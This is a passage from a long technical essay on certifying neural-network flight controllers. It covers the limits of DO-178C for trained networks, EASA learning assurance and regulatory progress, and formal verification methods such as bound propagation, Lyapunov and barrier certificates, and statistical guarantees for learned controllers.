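The developer begins with high-level requirements, such as "warn the crew if the aircraft is too slow with its flaps up". Engineers refine each one into low-level requirements that a programmer can code from directly, such as "if the airspeed is below 110 knots and the flap angle is zero, switch on the warning". At the higher assurance levels, every line of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must trace forward to code. This helps reviewers find code that nobody asked for and that may do harm.

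Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. If a line never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the line should not exist. At level A, the testers must also show that the airspeed condition and the flap condition can each change the warning while the other stays fixed. Full coverage shows that the tests exercised every part of the code, which makes unintended behaviour much less likely to go unnoticed, but it does not prove that the code is right.

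### Why each step fails for a trained network

The first difficulty is that nobody can refine the requirement "recognise a runway sign" into rules about pixels, and a team that could would have little need for a network. The training examples take the place of low-level requirements, but no engineer has written down what the examples jointly require. In the FAA's analysis, the learned algorithm itself becomes the lower-level requirement, so the designer cannot validate it against the higher-level requirements.

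Traceability then loses its purpose, because no single parameter can be traced to a requirement. The code that runs the network can be, but it is a short loop of multiplications and additions that would be the same whether the network was excellent or terrible.

Structural coverage is too easy to achieve on a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, manufacturers that want airborne machine-learning systems approved. In slides from 2023, Collins Aerospace engineers added that full coverage of a network reveals neither unintended behaviour nor gaps in the requirements and data.

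Even the choice of test inputs relies on the assumption that software handles similar inputs alike, which does not hold for networks. A tester who has checked the stall warning at 90 knots need not check it at 91, because both speeds follow the same path through the code. There is no comparable reason to expect a network to treat two similar images alike.

Two case studies have nevertheless taken a network through DO-178C at the lower levels. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) shows that a network can meet the objectives for level D, largely because level D omits the objectives that are hard for a network to meet, including those for low-level requirements and structural coverage.

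*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the method to level C, for a system that uses two dissimilar networks to read airport signs. It treats the trained networks as the software design, including the low-level requirements, and uses tests of the networks to show that this design meets the high-level requirements. The developers must also verify that the test cases are correct. This is a reasonable way to meet the objectives, but it removes the safeguard that low-level requirements provide in ordinary software, where they state independently what the code should do. If the network is its own low-level requirement, checking the code against it shows only that the computer runs the network faithfully, so nearly all the evidence of correct behaviour must come from the tests.

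### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In a concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed learning assurance as a way to certify models whose parameters nobody can justify one by one. The developer instead justifies the data and training that produced the parameters, then measures the result. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on inputs that were not used in training.

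Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft equipment as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for each part, and the right arm goes up through tests of the part, the system and the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, making a W.

Collins Aerospace has built a function simple enough to illustrate these steps. It suggests the best cruising altitude to a pilot, who can ignore the suggestion. A conventional algorithm can find this altitude but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Collins took the function to the FAA rather than through EASA's process, so the steps, inputs and numbers below are hypothetical.

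The team first defines the operating domain. Suppose the network takes the aircraft's weight, the air temperature, the wind and the distance to go as inputs. The team states a range for each and notes which combinations can occur. It also requires the network's recommendation to be within 1,000 feet of the conventional algorithm's answer in at least 99% of cases, and never to exceed the aircraft's maximum altitude.

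The data must also be complete and representative. Complete data has examples from every part of the operating domain, and representative data has them in about the same proportions as in service. A single data set may not meet both requirements well. If one flight in a thousand takes off at maximum weight into a strong headwind, a representative set of 10,000 flights contains about ten such takeoffs, which may be too few to train on. The team might therefore train on an even spread of conditions and test on a realistic mix.

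Training data for the cruise function is unusually easy to produce. Dividing each of the four inputs into 20 bands gives 160,000 combinations, and the conventional algorithm can calculate the right answer for any of them. No such algorithm exists for a sign reader, so people have to label its images, and they make mistakes. An image of 640 by 480 pixels also has 307,200 pixel values, so no team could collect examples of every combination.

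Data management covers collecting the examples, cleaning them and dividing them into three sets. The team uses the training set to fit the parameters, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set to measure the final version. Related examples have to stay in the same set. If the team recorded real flights every second and assigned the seconds to the three sets at random, almost every test example would be nearly identical to one in the training set. The network would then score well by memorizing flights, so the team should assign each whole flight to a single set.

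During training, the team records the network structure, software versions, settings and data used for each version of the model, so that an auditor can trace how the team produced the final one. If the developer wants EASA to rely on the training tools to produce a good model, the tools need qualification too. EASA prefers developers to depend on the tools as little as possible and to verify their output.

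The team then measures the trained model on the test set. If the model passes, engineers convert it for the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the machine that trained it. They might round each parameter from 32 bits to 8, which can change some recommendations. EASA requires the developer to document every conversion and show that it has not made the model worse. DO-178C then applies as usual, because programmers have an exact description of the calculation their code must perform.

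At the end of the W, people who did not prepare the data or train the model verify both, and the installed system goes through separate tests against the original requirements. The developer also has to make the system explainable to the engineers who investigate its faults and the pilots who use its advice, and has to record data in service for monitoring and accident investigation. Changing the computer later can reopen the process, because the developer has to work out which objectives the change affects.

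### Evidence of generalisation and robustness

A network generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training examples. EASA asks for a numerical bound on the difference. One way to get a bound is to count how many different networks the training could have produced, because a larger choice makes it easier to find one that fits the examples by luck. If training chooses from N possible networks using n examples drawn independently from the operating domain, then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

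true error rate ≤ error rate on the examples + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose the cruise network has 2,000 parameters of 8 bits each. That allows 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ networks, so ln N is about 11,090. With a million training examples and 99% confidence, the square root is about 0.074. So even for a network that made no errors in training, the formula only guarantees an error rate of at most 7.4%. For a network with a million parameters, the square root is about 1.7, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

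A separate test set gives a much tighter bound. Because the team has fixed the network before testing it, N is 1 and its logarithm is zero. With 100,000 test examples, the square root falls to 0.0048. If the cruise network misses the 1,000-foot margin in 0.3% of tests, its true miss rate is below 0.78% with 99% confidence, which meets the 1% requirement.

The formula also shows why the developers should not have access to the test set. If they try 1,000 versions on it and keep the best, N is 1,000 and the margin grows from 0.48 to 0.76 percentage points, so the same result would no longer meet the requirement. The true margin would be even wider if they designed each version in response to the previous one's result.

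These calculations assume that the test examples come from the same conditions the aircraft will meet in service. If an airline moves the aircraft to hotter, higher airports, the bound is no longer guaranteed, however large the test set was. The bound also applies only to the average over the operating domain, so all the errors could fall on one rare kind of flight. The team therefore has to report results for separate parts of the domain, much as an examiner would for a performance profile.

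Robustness evidence shows how the network responds when its inputs are slightly wrong or unusual. The testers might change the aircraft's weight by 1%, about the error a poor fuel estimate would cause, and see how far the recommended altitude moves. The correct altitude itself jumps at certain weights, so the testers have to compare the network's jumps with the conventional algorithm's rather than forbid all jumps. They should also enter a weight of zero, as a failed sensor might, and check that the system rejects it.

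For a sign reader, the same work means adding rain, glare, blur and dirt to the images, and no one can say when that list is complete. These tests also sample only some of the possible disturbances, so showing that no disturbance within a stated size can change the answer requires a mathematical proof.

The real cruise function went through a shorter version of this process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain, its data and its training, along with test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance. Collins had deliberately chosen a level D function with a pilot in the loop, so the case shows that a network can be approved but gives little evidence about whether one that flies the aircraft could be.

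### What regulators have settled so far

EASA writes general guidance first and expects projects to follow it, while the FAA starts with projects and intends to generalise from them. Neither agency has finished. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications were still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described its programme to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Ryan (2026) reported the same week, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

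The 2024 issue of the concept paper covers level 1 systems, which assist a person, and level 2 systems, which can act automatically under a person's oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August.

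Both regulators may eventually accept ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, its American counterpart, has worked on AI since 2019. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

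The first edition of the standard will leave out most of the controllers under debate. The draft, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only supervised learning in systems that do not adapt in service, at level C or below. The working group plans a separate analysis, due on 30 June 2027, of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning. EASA also will not accept learned parts at levels A and B at first.

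This limit applies even when the network is only a small part of a larger system, because EASA requires the full rigour of the network's level. On a small drone, however, the FAA thinks level D may be enough even for a system that could lead to loss of control, so learned flight controllers may well gain approval there first. For highly critical frozen systems, the FAA estimated in 2024 that agreed methods might be possible in three to five years.

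### Factories and roads

Other industries have faced the same difficulty and handled it differently. Under IEC 61508, developers also earn a safety level by following a prescribed process. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, adds guidance for AI. In aviation, how much evidence a network needs depends mainly on the consequences of its failure. Under TR 5469, engineers also consider how well they can analyse the technology, and whether the AI carries out the safety function itself, only helps engineers design it, or is used elsewhere in the plant.

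Its three technology classes have been adopted in the draft third edition of IEC 61508. Existing standards are enough for class I. For class II they are not, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. For class III, engineers know of no adequate methods. A further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. A factory's neural network would presumably have to qualify for class II, and its developer would then face much the same work on data and testing as an aircraft supplier.

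Road vehicle standards separate hazards by their cause. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A camera network that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky has no fault in this sense, because it is running as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers such cases, which it calls insufficiencies of the intended functionality. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must find the unknown hazardous scenarios and make hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, rare enough.

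ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both road standards to AI. Like learning assurance, it calls for data requirements, a controlled development cycle and monitoring in service, and it organizes the evidence into a structured safety argument. The emphasis on unknown scenarios helps correct a weakness in the aviation approach, where careful documentation can make an operating domain look complete.

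### Does a good process make failures rare?

Even for ordinary software, nobody can convert good development into a failure rate, and a software level under DO-178C does not imply one. Regulators accept level A software in systems with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour because they believe careful development leaves few dangerous errors. The main evidence is that airliners have relied on such software for decades and coding errors have caused very few accidents. This record is encouraging, but nobody can tell from it how much is due to the development process and how much to backup systems, cautious designs and alert crews.

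The process also depends on the requirements being right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software on each responded to one faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified. In a learned system, many of the requirements are in the data, so such a mistake could go unnoticed among a million examples.

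Learned systems further weaken the link between careful development and safe behavior. An error in ordinary software is somebody's mistake, and a reviewer who finds it can remove it. A network can give wrong answers even if its data and development procedures were flawless, because a finite set of examples does not determine the right answer everywhere else. If a team trains the same network twice from different random starting values, the records of the two runs will be almost identical but the networks will make different errors, so an auditor could not determine which is safer by reviewing the procedures.

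However, a good process can make a measured error rate believable, though it cannot replace the measurement. The bound for the cruise function holds only if the test examples came from the operating domain, the developers kept them out of training, and the installed network is the one the team tested. Data records, version control and independent checks can establish these conditions, which a test score cannot do. This is the best argument for learning assurance, and it applies equally to a licensing examination.

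According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a related worry that the draft of ED-324 emphasises the development process at the expense of the product installed in the aircraft. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed model and then show that the model meets them. These properties include its expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain. EASA asks for many of the same measurements, so the two regulators disagree less about what evidence to collect than about which evidence should be decisive. The FAA has the better case on this point, because two networks with the same paperwork can perform differently.

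Even a network that tests well can fall far short of the target failure rates, though. Suppose a sign reader examines ten images a second and is right 99.9% of the time. It makes 36 mistakes an hour, while a major failure condition, the kind that calls for level C, is allowed only about once in 100,000 hours. Combining several images helps less than it might seem to, because a shadow that causes a mistake in one image is usually still there in the next, a tenth of a second later. The designer therefore needs some independent protection, such as a second network of a different kind, a monitor or a pilot who checks the sign.

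The hardest part is showing that the network has no harmful unintended behaviour. Working with NASA and industry, the FAA has explored three "overarching properties" as an alternative to DO-178C's objectives. Intent means the stated behaviour is what people need, correctness means the system delivers it, and innocuity means anything else in the system is harmless. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues tried the approach on an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway, using structured arguments to connect the evidence to the properties.

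The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In ordinary software, traceability and structural coverage partly address it by exposing code that serves no requirement. A network has no separate piece of code for an unwanted behaviour that a reviewer could find and remove. Learning assurance can make such behaviour less likely through better data and wider tests, but the tests still cover only a sample of the inputs. At levels A and B, where an unwanted behaviour could kill, neither EASA nor ED-324 yet accepts learning assurance as enough.

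## The case for mathematical proof of the controller's behaviour

Each flight test of an autopilot covers one flight through one sequence of gusts, whereas a proof can cover every flight that starts within a stated range of altitudes and speeds, including those nobody thought to test. Advocates of formal verification want such a proof before a learned controller enters service. They regard a network as a long formula, and people can prove things about a formula without knowing where its numbers came from. If the proof succeeds, it no longer matters that nobody can trace the parameters to a requirement. The proof also rules out harmful behaviour that the tests missed, but only for the property proved.

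Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared random tests with a worst-case analysis of a simulated rover that steers around obstacles using an imperfect estimate of its own position. They ran 10,000 trips with random estimation errors from each starting state on a grid, and the results had settled after the first thousand. The tests missed many starting states from which the analysis found a collision. The analysis also produced sequences of errors that cause collisions, so these were not false alarms. Random errors presumably cancel out on most trips, whereas a collision needs several in a row that push the rover the same way.

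### Proving a property of a network alone

The networks in most of this work are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 1 and whose output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.8. Testing x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would never give a y above 0.5, but would leave the values in between unchecked.

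Interval arithmetic closes the gaps by computing with whole ranges. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the upper bound on y is 1 − 0 = 1. This is above 0.8, so the proof fails even though the network's output stays within the limit. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. The first term reaches 1 only at x = 1, while the second is 0 only when x is 0.5 or less, so y never reaches 1.

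The remedy is to split the range at x = 0.5 and keep x as a symbol. Below 0.5 the second term is zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 both terms are positive, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output is therefore at most 0.5 for every x, which proves the property. The split alone is not enough, because interval arithmetic on the upper half still gives a bound of 1.

This kind of case analysis becomes impossible for larger networks. Each neuron whose input can have either sign doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons would give about 10⁹⁰. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, avoids most of the cases by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. In the example, the second ReLU is never less than α(x − 0.5), for any slope α from 0 to 1. Subtracting this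 line instead of the ReLU gives

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

and the right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. A slope of 0 gives the useless bound of 1 again, but any slope from 0.4 upwards proves the property without a split, and a slope of 1 gives the exact answer, 0.5. The "alpha" in the verifier's name refers to its search for good slopes.

In a network with many layers, the verifier works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. The resulting linear formula bounds the network's output over a whole box of inputs, and its extreme value lies at a corner of the box. This procedure, called bound propagation, takes about as long as one backward pass in training.

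The bound is often too loose for a large box. The verifier then cuts the box in two, usually across the input that most affects the bound, and computes a new bound for each half. The lines fit more closely on a smaller box, and more of the ReLUs stay on one side of their kink, where a line fits exactly. The verifier sets aside every box where the new bound proves the property and cuts the others again. This method is called branch-and-bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

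Before attempting a proof, the verifier looks for a counterexample by adjusting inputs step by step towards a violation, because finding one makes a proof attempt pointless. A run can end with a proof or a counterexample. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown", and the engineer has learned nothing about whether the network is safe.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The field's standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its logic was a table of scores too large for much of the hardware on aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

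In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues used these networks to demonstrate a program called Reluplex. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. During the search, it temporarily allows neurons' inputs and outputs to violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. If it rules out every possibility without finding an input that breaks the property, the property holds for every input in the range.

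Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, for example, that the networks they checked never advise carrying on when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input for which one network violated a property its designers expected it to satisfy. A single verification query could take hours.

The proofs covered one piece of advice at a time. A network could satisfy every proven property and still cause a collision by switching its advice between left and right every second, so a proof of safe flight has to include how the aircraft responds to the advice.

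### Proving properties of the closed loop

The verifier therefore needs a model of the plant as well as the network. If x is the state (position, speed and so on), π the network and f the model, then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

gives the state one time step later. Take a much simplified autopilot whose only state is its altitude error e. Suppose bound propagation has shown that, for every error up to 100 metres, the network's command removes between 10% and 30% of the error within a second. The next error then lies between 0.7e and 0.9e.

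**Reachable sets.** The most direct method is to follow a whole set of states forward in time. Starting from a set X₀, the verifier computes sets with

Xₜ₊₁ ⊇ { f(x, π(x)) : x in Xₜ }

so that each contains every state the system could be in at that step, and perhaps some that it could not. If none of the sets up to step T overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe until then. An autopilot that starts 10 to 20 metres too high will be 7 to 18 metres too high after one second and 4.9 to 16.2 after two. The range widens at first, from 10 metres to 11 and then 11.3, because the calculation allows any correction between 10% and 30% at each altitude, although the network makes only one. Over many steps such slack can build up until the sets touch an unsafe state that the real system never reaches.

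The verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe states to all the states that might lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward calculations that meet near the end of the period, so neither has to cover all of it. To prove that a system avoids danger, the backward set must include every state that may lead to danger, even if it also includes some that don't. A proof that the system reaches a goal instead needs a set containing only states that are certain to lead there, even if some are left out.

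**Lyapunov functions.** Reachable sets normally cover a limited time. A Lyapunov function shows that the system settles at its target and stays there. It works like a measure of energy, V(x), which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. For the autopilot, V can simply be the size of the error and κ can be 0.1. An error of 100 metres then shrinks to less than 1 metre within 44 seconds.

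The condition has to hold only at states the system can visit, but verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN work on boxes of states. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and have the verifier check that, for every x in a box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls as required and the next state is still in the box. If the check succeeds, a system that starts in the box with V below ρ never leaves it, because V would have to rise to ρ first.

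**Barrier functions.** Sometimes the requirement is only that the system never enters a dangerous state. A barrier function h(x) is positive or zero on a safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, with f now giving the rate at which the state changes, the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −γh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0

for some positive γ. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but its speed of approach has to fall to zero at the edge.

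A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v from distance p, and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most b. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, so a suitable barrier function is h = p − v²/2b, the distance to spare. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from the obstacle, and b is 5 metres per second squared, it has 10 metres to spare. With γ = 0.5, the controller must already be braking at half strength or more. With nothing to spare, it must brake fully. The safe set excludes states in which the car has not hit the obstacle but no longer has room to stop. Here the proof is finished before the car moves, although engineers can also use a barrier function to filter commands while the car is moving.

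**Contraction.** A Lyapunov function concerns one resting point, whereas a drone often has to follow a moving path. A system contracts if any two of its possible motions come closer together:

d(f(x, π(x)), f(y, π(y))) ≤ λd(x, y)

for every pair of states x and y in the region, with λ below 1. The distance d weights the components of the state, such as metres and degrees of tilt, and the weights may vary from place to place. If the planned path is itself a possible motion of the drone, the drone converges to it from any nearby starting point, and the engineers don't need a new proof for every path.

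### Training a controller on its own counterexamples

Nobody can guess V, h or d for a complicated plant, so engineers usually train a second network, alongside the controller, to serve as the certificate. They first train both on sampled states until the condition holds at each one. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state where the condition fails. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and resume training. They repeat this until the verifier proves that no such state exists.

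Training a controller on the conditions it will be checked against does not undermine a proof as it would a test on sampled states, because the proof covers every state in the region and leaves no others there where the controller could fail. The proved property also holds however well or badly the network was trained, so a certifier can verify it by checking the final network without reviewing the training records.

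The loop does not always finish. According to Li and colleagues, it tends to need specially chosen starting parameters, and it can produce networks that satisfy the condition but are hard to verify. An alternative is to train on the verifier's bounds. The training program computes the worst value the condition could take in each box and adjusts the parameters to improve it, splitting the boxes where this fails. On a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane, the resulting controller was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

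Retraining can also damage behaviour that was already safe. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repair the controller instead. Their controllers divide the possible states into small cells and assign one action to each. When the reachable set includes an unsafe state, their program steps back through time until it finds a cell where a different action would have avoided the danger, since the wrong action may have come several steps before the crash. In an adaptive cruise control that must not hit the car in front, the repairs changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, while retraining the same controllers on their failures changed 97%.

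Kresse and colleagues also repaired a controller for a simulated car that had completed 1,000 test drives without an unsafe moment, but for which the verifier had found a possible violation after three time steps. The repair took 42 seconds and altered 39 cells, several of which the test drives had rarely visited. They do not know whether the danger was real or came from slack in the reachable sets. This may not matter much for approval, since a small change removed the doubt.

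### What engineers could prove by late 2026

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) certifies a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables, the most of any system in these recent proofs. The variables describe position, velocity, thrust and orientation. The controller and the certificate are separate networks, each with two layers of 32 neurons. Training and proof together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

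| Work | System | State variables | Controller | Time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kresse and colleagues | Cruise control | 2 | Logic circuit | About 19 seconds, with repair | No collision at any time, from about 96% of the avoidable states considered |
| Lin and colleagues | Rover with one obstacle | 3 | Two layers of 128 neurons | 27 seconds | No collision from states outside a computed danger zone, in an area of 20 by 10 metres |
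| Akinwande and colleagues | Car | 4 | Three network sizes | 260 to 409 seconds per property | Reaches its goal and avoids danger for 50 steps |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Aircraft orientation | 6 | Three network sizes | 58 minutes to 3 hours per property | The same, for 10 steps |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Two layers of 32 neurons | 11 minutes, with training | Contraction in a region 20 metres wide |

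The number of neurons seems to matter less than the number of state variables and the type of proof. For the aircraft, Akinwande and colleagues needed slightly longer with their smallest network than with one twice its size. Each extra state variable multiplies the work. Lin and colleagues solve their equations on a grid of about 100 points per variable, which makes a million points for three variables and would make 10²⁰ for ten.

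Harapanahalli and colleagues reached ten variables partly through their choice of how to write the contraction condition. It has two equivalent forms, and in their one-variable example interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5 for one and 0 for the other, so only the second proves contraction. The first bound is looser because, as in the two-ReLU network, interval arithmetic counts a quantity that appears several times in a formula as several independent quantities. They also used a theorem that reduces the number of extreme cases to check from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024.

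A proof that covers a large region may guarantee less than the region's size suggests, though. The quadrotor's region allows positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, with up to 22.5 degrees of roll and pitch. But Harapanahalli and colleagues proved only that motions converge while they remain inside the region, and some of their simulated flights left it before coming back. A guarantee for a whole flight requires a margin around the planned path that lies entirely inside the region. By the simplest bound they offer, a drone meant to hover level at the centre has this guarantee only if it starts within about 5.5 centimetres of the right spot, assuming everything else about its state is correct. The true margin is probably wider, but finding it takes a difficult search. The proof also puts no limit on the commands, so it could rely on the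 drone tilting faster than its motors allow.

These controllers are all small, and none reads a camera image. The systems are simulations with at most ten state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge. But an inner control loop that keeps an aircraft level is about this size, so it is already realistic to demand proof for some learned parts of a larger system.

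### The model and the real plant

A proof about the closed loop applies to the model f, and the real aircraft may behave differently. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tested a real quadrotor in a flight cage with a powerful fan. They had used a simplified linear model to derive a mathematical certificate for a conventional controller. That controller completed the course slowly in still air and failed when the fan was on. A neural controller that had trained with noise in its measurements and commands, and had passed only statistical tests, flew the course in both conditions. Curcio and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the mismatch between the linear model and the real drone.

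Advocates of proof reply that the model can include its own errors. The engineers add a disturbance w, which may take any value within stated limits and stands for gusts, worn parts and whatever else the model leaves out. The Lyapunov condition becomes

V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) is the most that the disturbance can add to V in one step. If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, a system that starts with V below ρ stays below it, provided that ν/κ is no more than ρ. Suppose gusts can move the simplified autopilot's aircraft by up to 2 metres each second. With κ = 0.1, an error that starts below 20 metres stays below 20. Gusts of 3 metres per second raise the figure to 30, the most that the specification in the earlier example allowed, and with anything stronger the proof no longer meets the specification.

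The proof thus replaces a question about the controller with one about how often gusts exceed the limit. If they do so once in 10,000 flight hours, the proof alone cannot support a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour, even though the mathematics is correct. This is still progress, because engineers can measure gusts without flying the new controller and may already have decades of records. But meeting the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures would require evidence about extremely rare gusts, which no theorem can provide.

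When nobody has a good model, engineers can build one from measurements. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, start with a list of terms that might appear in the plant's equations and fit their coefficients to recorded data. Because the data contain errors, many sets of coefficients are possible, so they derive conditions under which the controller is stable for all of them. This is better than picking one model and assuming it is right, but it still assumes that the list contains every term that matters. If ice on the wing adds an effect that is not on the list, the proof does not cover the real aircraft.

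### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof also needs a precise property. If the state includes the positions of the car and the pedestrian, "no pedestrian is hit" means that the distance between them must stay above zero. If the car has only pixels from a camera, the property can't be stated this way, because no one can define mathematically which images show a pedestrian in any clothing, light or posture.

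Engineers can prove only narrower properties of an image network. They can take one photograph of a pedestrian and prove that the network still reports a pedestrian after any change of up to 1% in each pixel. This covers an enormous number of images, but they would all look like the same photograph to a person. The proof does not cover the same pedestrian one step further to the left. A proof also does not help if the property is wrong. A proof that the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software met its requirements would have been valid but would not have prevented the crashes.

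Lin and colleagues avoid reasoning about pixels by treating the perception network as a source of bounded error. In their main example, a camera on an aircraft's wing photographs the runway during taxiing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from the images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, then asked how large the errors could be before a worst-case sequence took the aircraft off the runway, more than 10 metres from the centreline. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and taxis for 20 seconds, they proved safety with error limits wide enough to include 99.68% of the observed errors. The proof failed with limits that included 99.7%, but succeeded when they changed the steering settings.

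Here the proof covers the steering, but the evidence about perception still comes from testing. About 0.32% of the observed errors lie outside the proved limits. If the network used one new image per second and its errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error. Most of those runs would probably end safely, since a single bad estimate is much milder than the worst case assumed in the proof, which has the largest allowed error at every moment. But the proof does not cover those runs, and real images in rain or low sun might produce larger errors than the simulator did. The result is most useful as a target for the developers of the perception network, because it gives them a specific error limit to meet instead of a general goal such as "recognise the runway".

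### Exact mathematics and rounded arithmetic

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the onboard computer rounds after every step. In the two-ReLU example, the true maximum is 0.5 and the limit is 0.8, so rounding errors of one part in ten million don't matter. If the property were "at most 0.5", a single rounding error could violate it. Verifiers that run on ordinary processors also round, so engineers should distrust any proof without a margin.

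With Lyapunov functions, the margin disappears at the target, where V and its change are both zero. In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small area around the target and prove only that the system enters it and stays there. Hu and colleagues leave out a similar area but cover it with a separate calculation based on a linear approximation.

Rounding a network's parameters to 8 bits for the aircraft's computer produces a different network, which needs its own proof. Kresse and colleagues avoid this problem for the controller because theirs is a logic circuit from the start. It looks up actions in stored tables and does no rounding, so the verifier analyses the same circuit that runs. Their model of the car still needs approximations, which they deliberately make too wide.

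### Statistical guarantees over a region

When a full proof is out of reach, a weaker, statistical guarantee may still be possible for a region of starting states. Curcio and colleagues choose such a region, randomly sample starting states from it along with disturbances, and simulate each flight. They add every failure to the training data. When a long enough run of new simulations contains no failures, they conclude with 99% confidence that the controller fails in at most 1% of such flights. They then enlarge the region and repeat the process until no enlargement succeeds.

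Their quadrotor has twelve state variables, more than any system in the table, and the final region has 224 times the volume of the mathematically certified region. In twelve dimensions, a region needs to be only about 57% longer in every direction to have 224 times the volume. The certified region also belonged to the conventional controller, so the comparison does not show how large a region a proof about the neural controller would have covered.

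The guarantee is also an average over the region. Shrinking the region to 68% of its length in every direction leaves only 1% of its volume. A 1% failure rate would therefore allow the drone to fail from every starting state in that central part, where it will spend most of its time. This is very unlikely in practice, because flights that started further out succeeded, and they had to pass through the centre to reach their goal. A developer could rule it out by sampling the centre separately.

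A failure rate of up to 1% per flight is far above the limits for passenger aircraft, and the result depends on the simulator and the chosen mix of disturbances. But Curcio and colleagues found that the size of the verified region was a useful guide to performance outside their simulator. Controllers from the first stage of training, which they had verified only on the small initial region, crashed or failed to finish the course in a more realistic simulator, while the final versions completed it.

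## The case for confining the learned controller with a simpler, verified one

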